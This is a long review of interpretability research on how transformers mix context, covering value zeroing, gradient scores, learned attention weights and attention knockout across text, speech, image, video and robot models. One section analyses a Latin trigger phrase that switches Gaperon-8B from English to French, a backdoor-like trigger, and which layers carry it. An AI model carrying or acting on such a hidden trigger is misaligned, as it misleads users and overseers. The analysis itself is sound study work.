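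The comparison with gradients is also slightly uneven, because attention weights and value-zeroing scores were averaged over all layers, while most gradient scores came from the first layer. Computing Gradient × Input at the encoder's last layer raised BLEU by three to six points, which suggests that the choice of layer explains part of the gap.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a small transformer to reconstruct the maps from the source and target sentences. The better it could identify a method's three highest-scoring source words for each target word, the more that method's maps helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. They interpret this to mean that a transformer benefits most from the kind of pattern it can produce itself. This could explain why attention-like maps do well even if they are no more faithful, so the experiment is better evidence that the maps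 are useful than that they are faithful.

### Faithfulness in decoder-only models

Value zeroing did less well in a broader comparison by Huang and Chan, who tested nine methods, including a random one, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and of single sentences, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, answer "why" questions about stories, and continue biographies.

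The test randomly replaces input vectors with zeros, with probabilities that depend on each word's score $s_i$, rather than deleting the highest-scoring words. It then measures how much the model's predicted distribution over next tokens changes. A better score should preserve the prediction in the version of the test that tends to keep high-scoring words, and change it more in the version that tends to remove them.

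In earlier versions of these tests, a method with higher average scores kept more words and so had an advantage. On the film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and value zeroing only 8. Random scores appeared four times as good in the keeping test, at 0.132 against 0.032. Huang and Chan removed this bias by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

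$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised each curve by the area under it. The table gives averages over the five datasets, and higher is better. Grad-ELLM, their own method, is related to gradient times value and uses softened attention weights.

| Score | Llama: keeping | Llama: removing | Mistral: keeping | Mistral: removing |
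|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

Value zeroing clearly beat random scores in the keeping test but was close to raw attention in both models. In the removing test on Llama, it did worse than random scores. The ranking in that test is weak evidence because one dataset can reverse it. Value zeroing's poor result comes entirely from the yes-or-no questions, where the numbers were several times higher than on most other tasks and so dominated the average. Without that dataset, value zeroing ranks first with an average of 0.568, followed by attention weights at 0.567, Grad-ELLM at 0.550 and random scores at 0.502.

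Grad-ELLM also had the advantage of being tuned. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan chose how many layers it used based on its scores on the same measures, but they ran value zeroing with Inseq's default settings. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, value zeroing again did no better than random in the removing test, scoring 0.378 against 0.377, while attention weights scored 0.416.

The results changed when Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original text, as value zeroing does within a layer. Value zeroing then had the highest average in the removing test on Llama, 0.532, compared with 0.526 for the gradient-based method DeepLIFT, 0.500 for Grad-ELLM and 0.466 for random scores. But in the keeping test, DeepLIFT scored higher than value zeroing on Llama, 0.584 to 0.574, and several gradient methods also beat value zeroing on Mistral.

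They also deleted words in order of their scores, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded how often the model changed its answer in the three classification tasks. In Llama, value zeroing had the highest average, 0.286, compared with 0.276 for attention weights and 0.231 for a random order. In Mistral, attention weights did better, with 0.302 against 0.283 for value zeroing. Value zeroing therefore fell short of the theoretical upper bound that Huang and Chan had suggested for it, although they had warned that counting changed answers might weaken the bound.

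### Learning which attention heads to trust

Researchers who judge a score against the effects of removal can also train a score to predict those effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does this with a method called AT2. AT2 is only indirectly relevant to value zeroing because it does not intervene on value vectors, but it tests whether some calibration can make attention weights reliable.

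AT2 gives every attention head one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell h}$, for how far to trust it. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, is a weighted sum over layers and heads:

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from the generated text to the source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the generated ones. To learn the coefficients, the researchers removed random groups of sources from training examples and measured how the probability of the model's original response changed. After training, AT2 can score a new text from its attention weights without removing any sources.

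One of their examples shows why heads need separate coefficients. The language model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three relevant distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging all heads would mix the useful weights with the others.

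Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well AT2 traces a response to passages in the supplied text and, in a separate task, to the model's own intermediate reasoning. In one measure, they removed the $k$ highest-scoring sources and recorded how far the log-probability of the response fell. In the other, they removed many random groups of sources, predicted the result of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and correlated these predictions with the measured probabilities. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that remove sources separately for every example, and runs several times faster. Using AT2 to drop unimportant passages also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

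Removing random groups is a stricter test than deleting one word at a time. If two passages both contain the answer, some random groups will include both, and removing those groups will show that the response depends on them. A sum of scores can assign some importance to both passages, but it cannot fully represent this dependence because it treats the effects of the two removals as separate and additive. The same test could show whether value zeroing misses duplicated information in long texts. The agreement sentences could not show this because each has only one cue word.

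## Value zeroing in speech models

In a speech model, the tokens are short stretches of sound called frames, and one word usually covers many of them. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) adapted value zeroing to speech and tested it on French. In the recordings, the average word lasted 369 milliseconds and covered 19 frames. A single frame holds only part of a vowel or consonant, so the researchers scored pairs of words instead of pairs of frames.

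### From frames to words

To score words, one first has to know which frames belong to which word. A program called the Montreal Forced Aligner matches the transcript to the recording and gives the start and end time of each word. A proportion then turns a time $t$ into a frame number:

$$f = \left\lceil \frac{t}{T} \times F \right\rceil$$

Here $T$ is the length of the audio and $F$ the number of frames. Whisper pads every recording with silence to 30 seconds and turns it into 1,500 frames. A word that lasts from 1.20 to 1.57 seconds therefore covers frames 60 to 79.

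As with any word of several tokens, the researchers zero the value vectors of all frames in the source word $J$ together and average the cosine distances over the frames in the receiving word $I$. The formula in their paper uses the cosine instead of the cosine distance, but the description makes clear that the score measures change. Zeroing the frames together matters because neighbouring frames contain much the same sound, so if only one frame of a vowel were zeroed, the others could still provide information about that vowel.

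The researchers compared value zeroing with attention weights and with the 2020 norm-based score, which they averaged over all pairs of frames and all $H$ heads:

$$N_{I \leftarrow J} = \frac{1}{|I|\,|J|\,H} \sum_{n \in I} \sum_{m \in J} \sum_{h} \|\alpha_{nm}^h v_m^h W_O^h\|$$

The attention score has the same form, with $\alpha_{nm}^h$ alone inside the sum. Both scores divide by the number of source frames, $|J|$, but value zeroing does not, so it tends to give longer source words higher scores. Suppose a determiner covers 5 frames and a noun 25, and every frame adds the same small vector to the receiving frame. Each averaged score is then the same for both words. Zeroing the noun removes five times as much as zeroing the determiner, which makes its cosine distance about 25 times larger. French determiners are short, so this puts value zeroing at a disadvantage when the determiner is the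 cue.

Value zeroing gives three score matrices for an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper. The encoder matrix measures influence between sets of audio frames, the decoder matrix measures influence between pieces of the transcript written so far, and the cross matrix measures how much the frames of a spoken word contribute to a written word. An encoder-only model needs only the encoder matrix, since it produces the transcript directly from its frame vectors.

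### A test with French homophones

Written French marks number on nouns, adjectives and third-person verbs, but spoken French rarely does. For example, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same. When a model transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), the sound of the last word doesn't indicate whether it ends in "s". The model has to use the determiner "les", which sounds different from the singular "le", so "les" is the cue word and "livres" is the target.

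Mohebbi and colleagues searched the French test recordings of Common Voice, a public collection of transcribed speech, for three grammatical patterns. They excluded nouns with irregular plurals, such as "œil" (plural "yeux"), and verbs whose singular and plural forms sound different. They kept only recordings in which all five models transcribed both the cue and the target correctly. This left 1,000 recordings: 720 with a determiner and a noun, 257 with a pronoun and a verb, and 23 with a noun phrase and a verb.

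Three of the models were Whisper base, small and medium, with 6, 12 and 24 layers. The other two, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, are 24-layer encoder-only models from the wav2vec 2.0 family. XLSR-53 was pretrained on 56,000 hours of unlabelled speech in 53 languages and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French, and both were then fine-tuned to transcribe French. As a control, the researchers computed the scores for copies of the models with random weights.

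In XLSR-53, the cue word contributed most to the target in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. With random weights, the cue word's contribution was low and even across the layers. XLSR-1 showed the same pattern as XLSR-53.

In Whisper-medium, the encoder's scores for the cue were barely higher than with random weights, except for a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The decoder clearly relied on the cue, mainly through its own text. For "On y trouve un aéroport" ("There is an airport there"), value zeroing at layer 10 of the decoder linked "trouve" to the written "On", and "aéroport" to the written "un". The other Whisper sizes behaved similarly.

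The random-weight copies show that the architecture alone does not produce these patterns. They do not rule out a learned preference for neighbouring words, which would also give the cue a high score because a determiner usually stands next to or near its noun. A stricter control would compare the cue with the word on the other side of the target.

### Probing and silencing

Mohebbi and colleagues therefore checked the scores in two other ways. They first trained a simple classifier to predict singular or plural from the target word's vectors in each layer. In both XLSR models, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, especially at layer 10, where the cue scores were also high. In Whisper's encoders, accuracy rose gradually, but in the medium model it jumped at layer 20, one of the layers where the cue's score rose slightly.

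In Whisper's decoders, accuracy was close to 100 per cent, but it was also very high with random weights. The researchers suggest that the classifier simply recognised the written words, so this result does not show that the decoder took the number from the cue.

In the second check, the researchers removed the cue from the input and measured how much the model's confidence in the target word fell. Silencing the cue in the audio caused a significant drop in the encoder-only models but had no significant effect in Whisper. Whisper's confidence did fall significantly when they replaced the cue in its own transcript with a marker for an unknown word. Doing both at once produced the same drop as changing the transcript alone.

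Whisper therefore needs the audio of "les" to write the word, but then takes the number from its own text when it writes "livres". The silencing test kept "les" in the transcript, so it blocked only the direct route from the audio to "livres". The result with both changes also shows that the spoken cue does not make up for a missing written one. Some of the drop may come from the unknown-word marker, which is unusual in the decoder's own transcript. Replacing an unrelated word with the same marker would show how much.

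The authors chose these sentences because each target depends on a single cue, and they name this as a limitation. In sentences with several cues, the cues could support or contradict one another, and silencing one might have no effect. For Whisper's decoder, even the chosen sentences can contain more than one cue. One recording includes "le septième titre" ("the seventh title"). "Septième" sounds the same in the singular and the plural, but its written form here has no plural "s", so the decoder can also get the number from the spelling.

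Some pronouns have the opposite problem. "Il" and "ils" sound alike before a consonant, and before a vowel only a linking "z" sound marks the plural, as in "ils ignorent". If the alignment program assigns this sound to the verb, the cue is in the target verb's own frames, and a word-level score would miss it.

### Why the scores agreed more closely than in BERT

Value zeroing and the norm-based score largely agreed in the speech models, although value zeroing showed a stronger reliance on the cue in Whisper's decoder. In the BERT tests, value zeroing had highlighted the cue more than the norm-based scores did in every layer. Mohebbi and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the following reasons are conjecture.

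Averaging over frames probably hides many disagreements between value zeroing and the norm-based score in the encoder. Two words of average length have 361 pairs of frames, and a feed-forward unit may exaggerate the effect on one frame and reduce it on another. In the decoder, where the two scores differed, most words are a single token, which leaves nothing to average. Computing both scores for single frames in the encoder would test this explanation.

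The position of layer normalisation may also matter. BERT normalises the vector after attention, a step that the 2020 norm-based score leaves out. The speech models normalise before attention and carry the attention output unchanged to the end of the layer, where the feed-forward network's output is added to it. The norm-based score therefore captures more of what value zeroing measures in the speech models than in BERT.

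The speech comparison was also less demanding. The researchers compared the general shape of the curves across layers, while the BERT study reported correlations. A determiner next to its noun may also be easier to detect than a subject separated from its verb by a distracting noun.

Raw attention weights were nearly uniform across layers and revealed little about the cue. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found attention more informative in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, which examines the decoder's attention to the audio in three speech recognition and translation models with 125 to 878 million parameters. They compared the weights with a removal method, which masks parts of the sound at random and measures how the predicted word changes. By their estimate, attention captures about half of the relevance of the input. When they removed the encoder's output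 vectors instead of parts of the sound, attention captured 52 to 75 per cent at best. They attribute the difference to context mixing in the encoder, whose output at one moment already contains information from other moments.

The two studies are compatible because they test attention weights against different criteria. In the comparison by Papi and colleagues, the weights score well mainly if they indicate where in the recording the current word occurs. In the French study, they had to indicate which other word determines its spelling. The removal method also has a side effect, because setting an encoder vector to zero makes both its key and its value zero. The decoder can therefore still give the vector attention weight, as in the earlier example of an artificial sink.

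### Does speech translation listen to the audio?

A traditional speech translation system, known as a cascade, transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript without using the speech again. In the chain-of-thought version, one language model writes the transcript and then the translation, and the speech stays in its context throughout. The model could therefore correct errors in the transcript or use the speaker's emphasis. *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) used value zeroing to test whether it does.

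They extended a translation model with 7 billion parameters to read speech as 25 units per second, each from a set of 500. With the Inseq library, they computed a value-zeroing score for every token, added up the scores separately for the speech, the transcript and the translation so far, and averaged each sum over the translated words. The three averages add up to one, apart from a small share for special tokens.

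The researchers trained three versions of the model. The base version learned translation only from chain-of-thought examples. For the dual version, 75 per cent of the examples were direct translations from speech, without a transcript. For the noisy version, they put errors into the transcripts of 25 per cent of the examples.

| Version | Speech share | Emphasis score, cascade | Emphasis score, chain of thought | Translation quality, chain of thought |
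|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.023 | 15.3 | 16.6 | 86.7 |
| Dual | 0.035 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 89.0 |
| Noisy | 0.051 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 87.8 |

In the base version, the speech supplied only 2.3 per cent of the total on average. The share was about one and a half times as high in the dual version and more than twice as high in the noisy one, mostly because of the middle and later layers. The share peaked slightly at layer 4 in all three versions, and the researchers do not explain why.

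These shares probably understate the role of the speech, because Romero-Díaz and colleagues added up the scores of single tokens. Suppose a spoken word spans ten units that each add the same small vector. With cosine distance, the ten separate scores add up to only about a tenth of the score for zeroing all ten together. A single transcript token that made the same total contribution would get the same score as the ten units zeroed together. The problem affects all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the shares.

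A low share also means only that the translation takes little directly from the speech. Information about emphasis could still reach it indirectly through the transcript tokens, which can attend to the speech, just as Whisper's written determiner relays what the model has heard. Two further tests include such indirect routes, because they compare the chain-of-thought method with a cascade that has no access to the speech.

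In one test, the researchers replaced up to 30 per cent of a transcript with fluent but unrelated words, such as "The sun shines" in place of "The crust is". A model that uses the speech should be able to recover the original meaning. The base version got worse at almost the same rate with both methods, so it apparently made little use of the speech by any route. The dual version was slightly more robust and the noisy version was much more robust, although the noisy version still relied mainly on the transcript.

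The emphasis scores in the table come from pairs of recordings with the same words but different emphasis, which changes the correct translation. The score is the percentage of pairs in which each translation matches its own reference better than the other recording's. Access to the speech raised the score by 1.3 points in the base version and by 2.2 in the noisy one. All the scores are low, so even the noisy version usually failed to translate the difference in emphasis correctly.

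### How much context a frame depends on

Derivatives offer another way to measure how a speech model uses context. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, define the influence of input frame $\tau$ on the vector $h_t$ in a later layer as

$$s(t, \tau) = \left\| \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\|_F$$

Meng and colleagues measure the influence of one frame on another as the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives between the two vectors. The full table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. They add up the influence of all frames at the same distance from the receiving frame and divide by the total over a ten-second window. If $S(0)$ is the receiving frame's own share, then $1 - S(0)$, which they call contextualisation, measures how much its vector depends on the surrounding frames.

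Value zeroing measures how much a source contributes within one layer, while the Jacobian measures how sensitive a vector is to the input through all the layers below. The Jacobian therefore includes the effects of changes in the attention weights and of information passed through other frames. Like other plain gradients, it ignores the size of the input, so a loud and a quiet sound can have the same measured influence. It needs no labels or word boundaries, but it takes one backward pass for every entry of the receiving vector.

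Meng and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer to track pitch, to recognise speech sounds and to recognise words. Influence fell steeply with distance in all three, but the model for words depended on the widest context and the one for pitch on the narrowest. They also examined HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, three models that learned from unlabelled speech. In these, contextualisation rose until about layer 7 and then stayed roughly flat, at a lower level than in the model trained on speech sounds. Classifiers generally predicted sounds or words better from layers with more contextualisation.

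The researchers confirmed HuBERT's short range by removing the audio outside a window around each frame. They estimate that HuBERT uses about two seconds on either side. When HuBERT was given all the earlier audio but only 400 milliseconds of what follows, a classifier using its vectors misidentified 12.5 per cent of speech sounds, compared with 11.9 per cent for the full recording. HuBERT could therefore process live speech with a short delay and no retraining.

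A range of two seconds easily includes a determiner before its noun, so the result fits the cue scores in XLSR-53. It also fits *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024), which found that wav2vec 2.0 uses neighbouring sounds, but not the meaning of the sentence, to recognise a word with an altered pronunciation. But averages over all frames can hide rare dependencies. If one word in fifty needed a cue from three seconds earlier, the average influence at that distance would still be close to zero.

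### Patching and knockout in speech recognition

The French study suggests that Whisper's encoder leaves context mostly to the decoder, but Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, found evidence that the encoder also uses context. They created 700 artificial recordings in which the speaker says an unexpected word that resembles a likelier one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. They then replaced the output of individual components with the output for white noise, or mixed the two. Changes in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and changes in the decoder did so in 126. In Qwen2-Audio, which combines the same encoder with a language model, the figures were 171 and 147 out of 251.

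Glazer and colleagues conclude that expectations about meaning arise partly in the encoder. Simple classifiers support this, since they distinguished pairs of categories such as fruit and clothing from the last encoder layer with an average accuracy of 85.6 per cent. The patching result is weaker evidence because the spoken word was probably the model's second choice in many of these cases, so almost any disturbance could have made the model output it. Counting how often the same changes spoil correct transcriptions would help distinguish the two explanations. The French study measured only grammatical number, which the decoder can read from its own text, so the encoder could still process other kinds of context.

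Glazer and colleagues also looked for the source of repetition loops, in which Whisper writes the same phrase over and over. They used 102 recordings that tend to cause such loops. Intervening on the decoder's attention to the audio in layer 23 stopped 76 per cent of the loops, and doing so in layer 18 stopped another 13 per cent. Targeting just one head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78 per cent. Changing the decoder's feed-forward networks or its attention to its own text had no measurable effect.

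*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) also links the loops to the decoder. With 30 per cent of the audio masked, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 extra words, 86 per cent of them in repetition loops. In wav2vec 2.0, which has no decoder, that share was under 2 per cent. Whisper can also invent text when a recording contains no speech, and different heads seem to be involved. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) masked the decoder's 20 self-attention heads one at a time. Masking one head reduced invented text on city noises by more than 30 per cent. Masking any of seven others also reduced it, while masking any of the remaining twelve increased it.

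Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, applied attention knockout to four audio language models, which receive encoded sound together with a written prompt. In windows of five layers, they blocked one of three routes at a time: from the audio to the prompt, from the prompt to the answer, or from the audio directly to the answer. For speech recognition, blocking the direct route generally raised the word error rate most. In one model, Step-Audio-R1, blocking the route from the prompt to the answer also had a pronounced effect. For questions about the audio, the two routes through the prompt mattered more than the direct one.

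The difference makes sense, because a transcript needs new detail from the audio for every word, while the answer to a question may need only one fact already passed from the audio to the prompt tokens. The researchers warn that knockout also raises the remaining attention weights. This could be a particular problem here, since blocking all audio tokens together redistributes their combined weight, which can be large even if each token's weight is small.

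Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced the audio with silence and then restored the normal vector of one text token at a time. For questions about a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about an animal sound, restoring the last token before the answer recovered the most probability. This is compatible with the result for questions, despite the apparent conflict, because that token's vector contains whatever it has received by any route, including through the rest of the prompt.

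## Knockout findings in newer language and multimodal models

In models that answer questions about images, as in the audio models, information can reach the answer directly or through the words of the prompt. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which a decoder-only language model processes as tokens placed before the question. The question tokens can attend to the image tokens, but not the other way round.

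### Images and questions

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked each route in four models of the LLaVA family. They used about 5,500 questions of six types from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. One question is "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. They blocked each route in nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer.

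Blocking the last position from attending to the image had almost no effect for most question types. Blocking it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30 per cent, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect. It lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average in layers 0 to 4, with a second drop of about 21 per cent around layer 10 for four of the six question types. The answer therefore depends on the image mainly through the question tokens, which take in visual information and later pass it to the last position.

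GQA also records each object's location in the picture, so Zhang and colleagues could block the patches showing the objects in the question separately from the rest. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches for most of the second. The researchers conclude that the model first transfers general information about the image to the question tokens and then adds details of the relevant objects.

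The second stage has better support than the first. The other patches usually outnumber the object patches, so blocking them removes more attention weight, and renormalisation may cause part of the early drop. Blocking equal numbers of patches from each group would help test this. The image encoder has also already mixed information between patches, so a patch beside the door may contain information about the door. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7b, the other patches mattered less in the early layers.

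Zhang and colleagues found consistent timing with a method that blocks nothing. They translated the last position's vector into words at each layer, and the probability of the correct answer rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 per cent around the middle of the network. The answer appeared first in lower case, then with a capital letter in later layers.

### Video

In a video, attention can also connect tokens in different frames. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) compared LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which was trained on still images, with a version they fine-tuned on questions about videos. Each video had eight frames, with 144 tokens per frame. The test questions came from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests understanding of order and movement.

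Blocking each frame's tokens from attending to earlier frames in the early-to-middle layers made the answers of the model fine-tuned on video less probable in all five tasks, but hardly affected the image-only model in most of them. Because both models have the same architecture and lost the same attention connections, the difference suggests that training on video taught the model to use those connections.

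Kim and colleagues then blocked attention between frames in the first 16 of the model's 32 layers. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy without the block was 100 per cent.

| Task | Answer options | Accuracy after blocking | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and their opposites | 2 | 75.9 | 50 |
| Order of actions | 2 | 79.8 | 50 |
| Order of scenes | 2 | 82.0 | 50 |
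| Direction of movement | 4 | 55.2 | 25 |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 39.2 | 25 |

The drops range from 18.0 to 60.8 percentage points, but they are not directly comparable, because random guessing would produce a drop of 50 points with two options and 75 with four. The block removed 36 to 48 per cent of the advantage over guessing in the first three tasks, 60 per cent in the fourth and 81 per cent in the fifth. The correct answers kept for the test include lucky guesses, and almost any disturbance would turn some of these into errors. The model's overall accuracy on TVBench was 51.5 per cent, so lucky guesses may account for a considerable part of the drop. However, the model's free-form answers suggest a specific loss of information about time. With the block, for example, the model wrote that a purple sphere that had moved to the right "moves to the left".

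The later steps resembled those in the image models. Video information reached the question tokens in the early-to-middle layers and moved from there to the last position in the middle-to-late layers, mostly from the tokens of the correct answer option. In tasks about actions and scenes, the information reached the option tokens mainly from the video, while in tasks about directions and counts it first went to the question words that name the object.

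To test whether these routes are enough, Kim and colleagues kept them open and blocked everything else. In the fine-tuned 7B model, they kept attention between frames in roughly layers 6 to 15, from the question to the video in layers 6 to 20, and from the last position to the question in layers 16 to 25. With only 42 per cent of the edges left, accuracy on TVBench was 51.2 per cent, compared with 51.5 for the full model. When they kept the same number of edges at random, accuracy fell to 40.1. On TOMATO, a second benchmark, accuracy was 29.2 per cent with the chosen routes, 30.2 with the full model and 23.1 with random edges. TOMATO is the fairer test because the researchers had used TVBench tasks to choose the layers.

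Random blocking is a lenient control because it removes some of many kinds of connection at once. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, it cut accuracy on TVBench from 55.2 to 22.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so it probably damaged the model's processing in general. Keeping the same groups of connections but in the wrong layers would be a stricter test of whether each group matters in particular layers.

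### Reading the prompt and generating actions

Models that generate a sequence work in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores each token's keys and values. It then generates new tokens, which attend to these stored vectors. Blocking attention between prompt tokens during prefill changes the stored vectors. Blocking attention from new tokens to the prompt leaves those vectors intact but limits what the new tokens can take from them.

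Shi and colleagues applied both kinds of block to the robot-control models π0.5 and OpenVLA. The table gives success rates averaged over their four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per set.

| Blocked in all layers | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9 | 70.5 |
| Prefill: text and images from each other | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Generation: action tokens from images | 1.0 | 23.4 |
| Generation: action tokens from text | 83.1 | 0.0 |

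During generation, π0.5 depends almost entirely on direct access to the images, while OpenVLA depends more on the text. OpenVLA still succeeds in nearly a quarter of attempts when its action tokens cannot attend to the images, but it never succeeds when its text tokens cannot attend to them. This is probably because its text tokens can pass on visual information, as in LLaVA.

As a control, Shi and colleagues blocked attention to tokens that they expected to matter little. Performance fell by 1.3 percentage points when π0.5's action tokens could not attend to the instruction, and by 0.4 points when OpenVLA's could not attend to a newline token. An all-layer knockout therefore does not always do serious damage. But a newline is a single token, so blocking it disturbs attention much less than blocking a whole image or prompt.

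The figure of 1.3 points also affects how to interpret the average drop of 13.8 points from blocking the text in π0.5. That text includes a start marker and a newline as well as the instruction. If the two averages cover the same tasks, most of the drop came from blocking these extra tokens, not the words of the instruction. This would fit the finding by Zheng and colleagues that the start marker is an attention sink in π0.5. OpenVLA's prompt also surrounds the instruction with fixed wording, so blocking all of the text does not show which part the action tokens depended on.

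Success rates are harder to interpret than the probability of one answer, because a robot takes many actions per attempt and errors accumulate. If an attempt needed 100 correct actions in a row, lowering the accuracy of each action from 100 to 97 per cent would reduce the success rate to about 5 per cent. A success rate near zero therefore does not show that the action tokens lost nearly all useful information.

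### The order of a multiple-choice prompt

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) used knockout to explain why language models answer reading questions better when the passage comes first. They tested 21 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets with four answer options per question. When the passage comes last, the option tokens cannot attend to it. Ok and Lee imitated this by keeping the passage first and blocking the option tokens from attending to it.

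| Prompt | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE-M | RACE-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.1 | 94.2 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from it | 30.5 | 60.9 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Passage last | 32.9 | 86.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 54.5 |

The block lowered average accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, or 39 per cent of its original value. Ok and Lee conclude that the options' access to the passage is critical.

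The size of this drop is misleading, however. Putting the passage last blocks even more attention paths, since the question cannot attend to the passage either, yet it lowers accuracy by only 14.7 points, to nearly the same level as with no passage. Blocking the options' attention to the passage therefore hurt accuracy more than removing the passage did, so the block must have done more than remove information. Renormalisation may be part of the cause, since a long passage can hold much of the options' attention weight. Blocking other edges with a similar total weight, as a control, would show how much of the drop this explains.

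Other experiments that don't have this problem also support the explanation. When the passage came last, replacing the options' vectors with those from the passage-first prompt raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. In encoder-only models, where every token can attend to the whole prompt, the order made almost no difference. The researchers found little support for two rival explanations, because the models could still repeat the options accurately and five examples of the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 per cent.

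### The language-switching trigger

Kulumba and colleagues used a variant of knockout to study a Latin trigger phrase that makes Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, switch from English to French. In chosen layers, they set the stored keys and values of all nine trigger tokens to zero. Tokens with zero keys still receive some attention weight, so this is not a strict knockout. The researchers then compared the average logits of French and English words. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

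Layers 0 and 17 proved critical. When the researchers blocked layers starting from layer 0, the model preferred English no matter how many layers they blocked. Blocking only late layers changed nothing, but the preference for French weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. The researchers plot these effects without giving percentages.

The result for layer 0 may reflect how the model assembles the words of the trigger. Zeroing the keys and values affects every token that attends to the trigger, including the trigger's own tokens. The order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. The model preferred French after 98 per cent of prompts with the normal trigger, but after only 12 per cent when the trigger's nine tokens were in random order. Every order of the three words except the complete reversal triggered French at least 96 per cent of the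 time. If the model starts joining the tokens of a word in layer 0, zeroing the keys and values there would stop it from recognising the words.

The evidence for layer 17 is less clear. Restoring its attention output in a corrupted run recovered 22 per cent of the preference for French, but the effect varied widely between prompts. Zeroing its whole attention output did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to confirm the layer's role. Zeroing the keys and values may therefore have done damage by distorting the attention weights as well as by removing information about the trigger.

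### Control edges and random heads

*Deneb-Vritra* compares several kinds of edge in the same layers of Laya, a 28-layer encoder with 421 million parameters that answers questions about a text by choosing from several options. Each option has a marker token followed by a short name and a description, and the model computes the option's score from the marker's vector.

The researchers moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description, which they called the name shortcut. In a version they had fine-tuned, it occurred in 66.9 per cent of 320 questions. Blocking each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2 per cent. The table shows how often the name shortcut occurred in the half of the questions they had not used to select heads and layers, and the accuracy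 with the original names for all 320.

| Markers blocked from, in layers 14–17 | Name shortcut | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Their own option's name | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Their own option's description | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| The other options | 71.9 | 90.3 |
| The question | 75.0 | 90.9 |
| The text | 76.2 | 90.3 |

Only blocking the option's own name or description had a large effect, and the two effects went in opposite directions. Across all windows and six types of control edge, the name shortcut never moved more than 5.9 points from its original rate. Renormalisation is an unlikely explanation because blocking the question freed more attention weight than blocking the names, yet did not change the result. The question received on average 27.4 per cent of the markers' attention in the middle layers, compared with 12.3 per cent for the names in the layers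 where they received most.

Blocking the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3 per cent, although the questions are about that text. The markers could still receive information from the text through other tokens, or in two layers after the encoder that mix all tokens.

The same experiment showed how a model can seem to have lost a habit when it has only learned to overrule it. The researchers trained another version on examples with changed names, including some attached to the wrong descriptions, and its shortcut rate was about 11 per cent. When they blocked the markers from attending to the descriptions in versions trained this way, the shortcut rate returned to 56 to 58 per cent. These models evidently still read the names but gave more weight to the descriptions.

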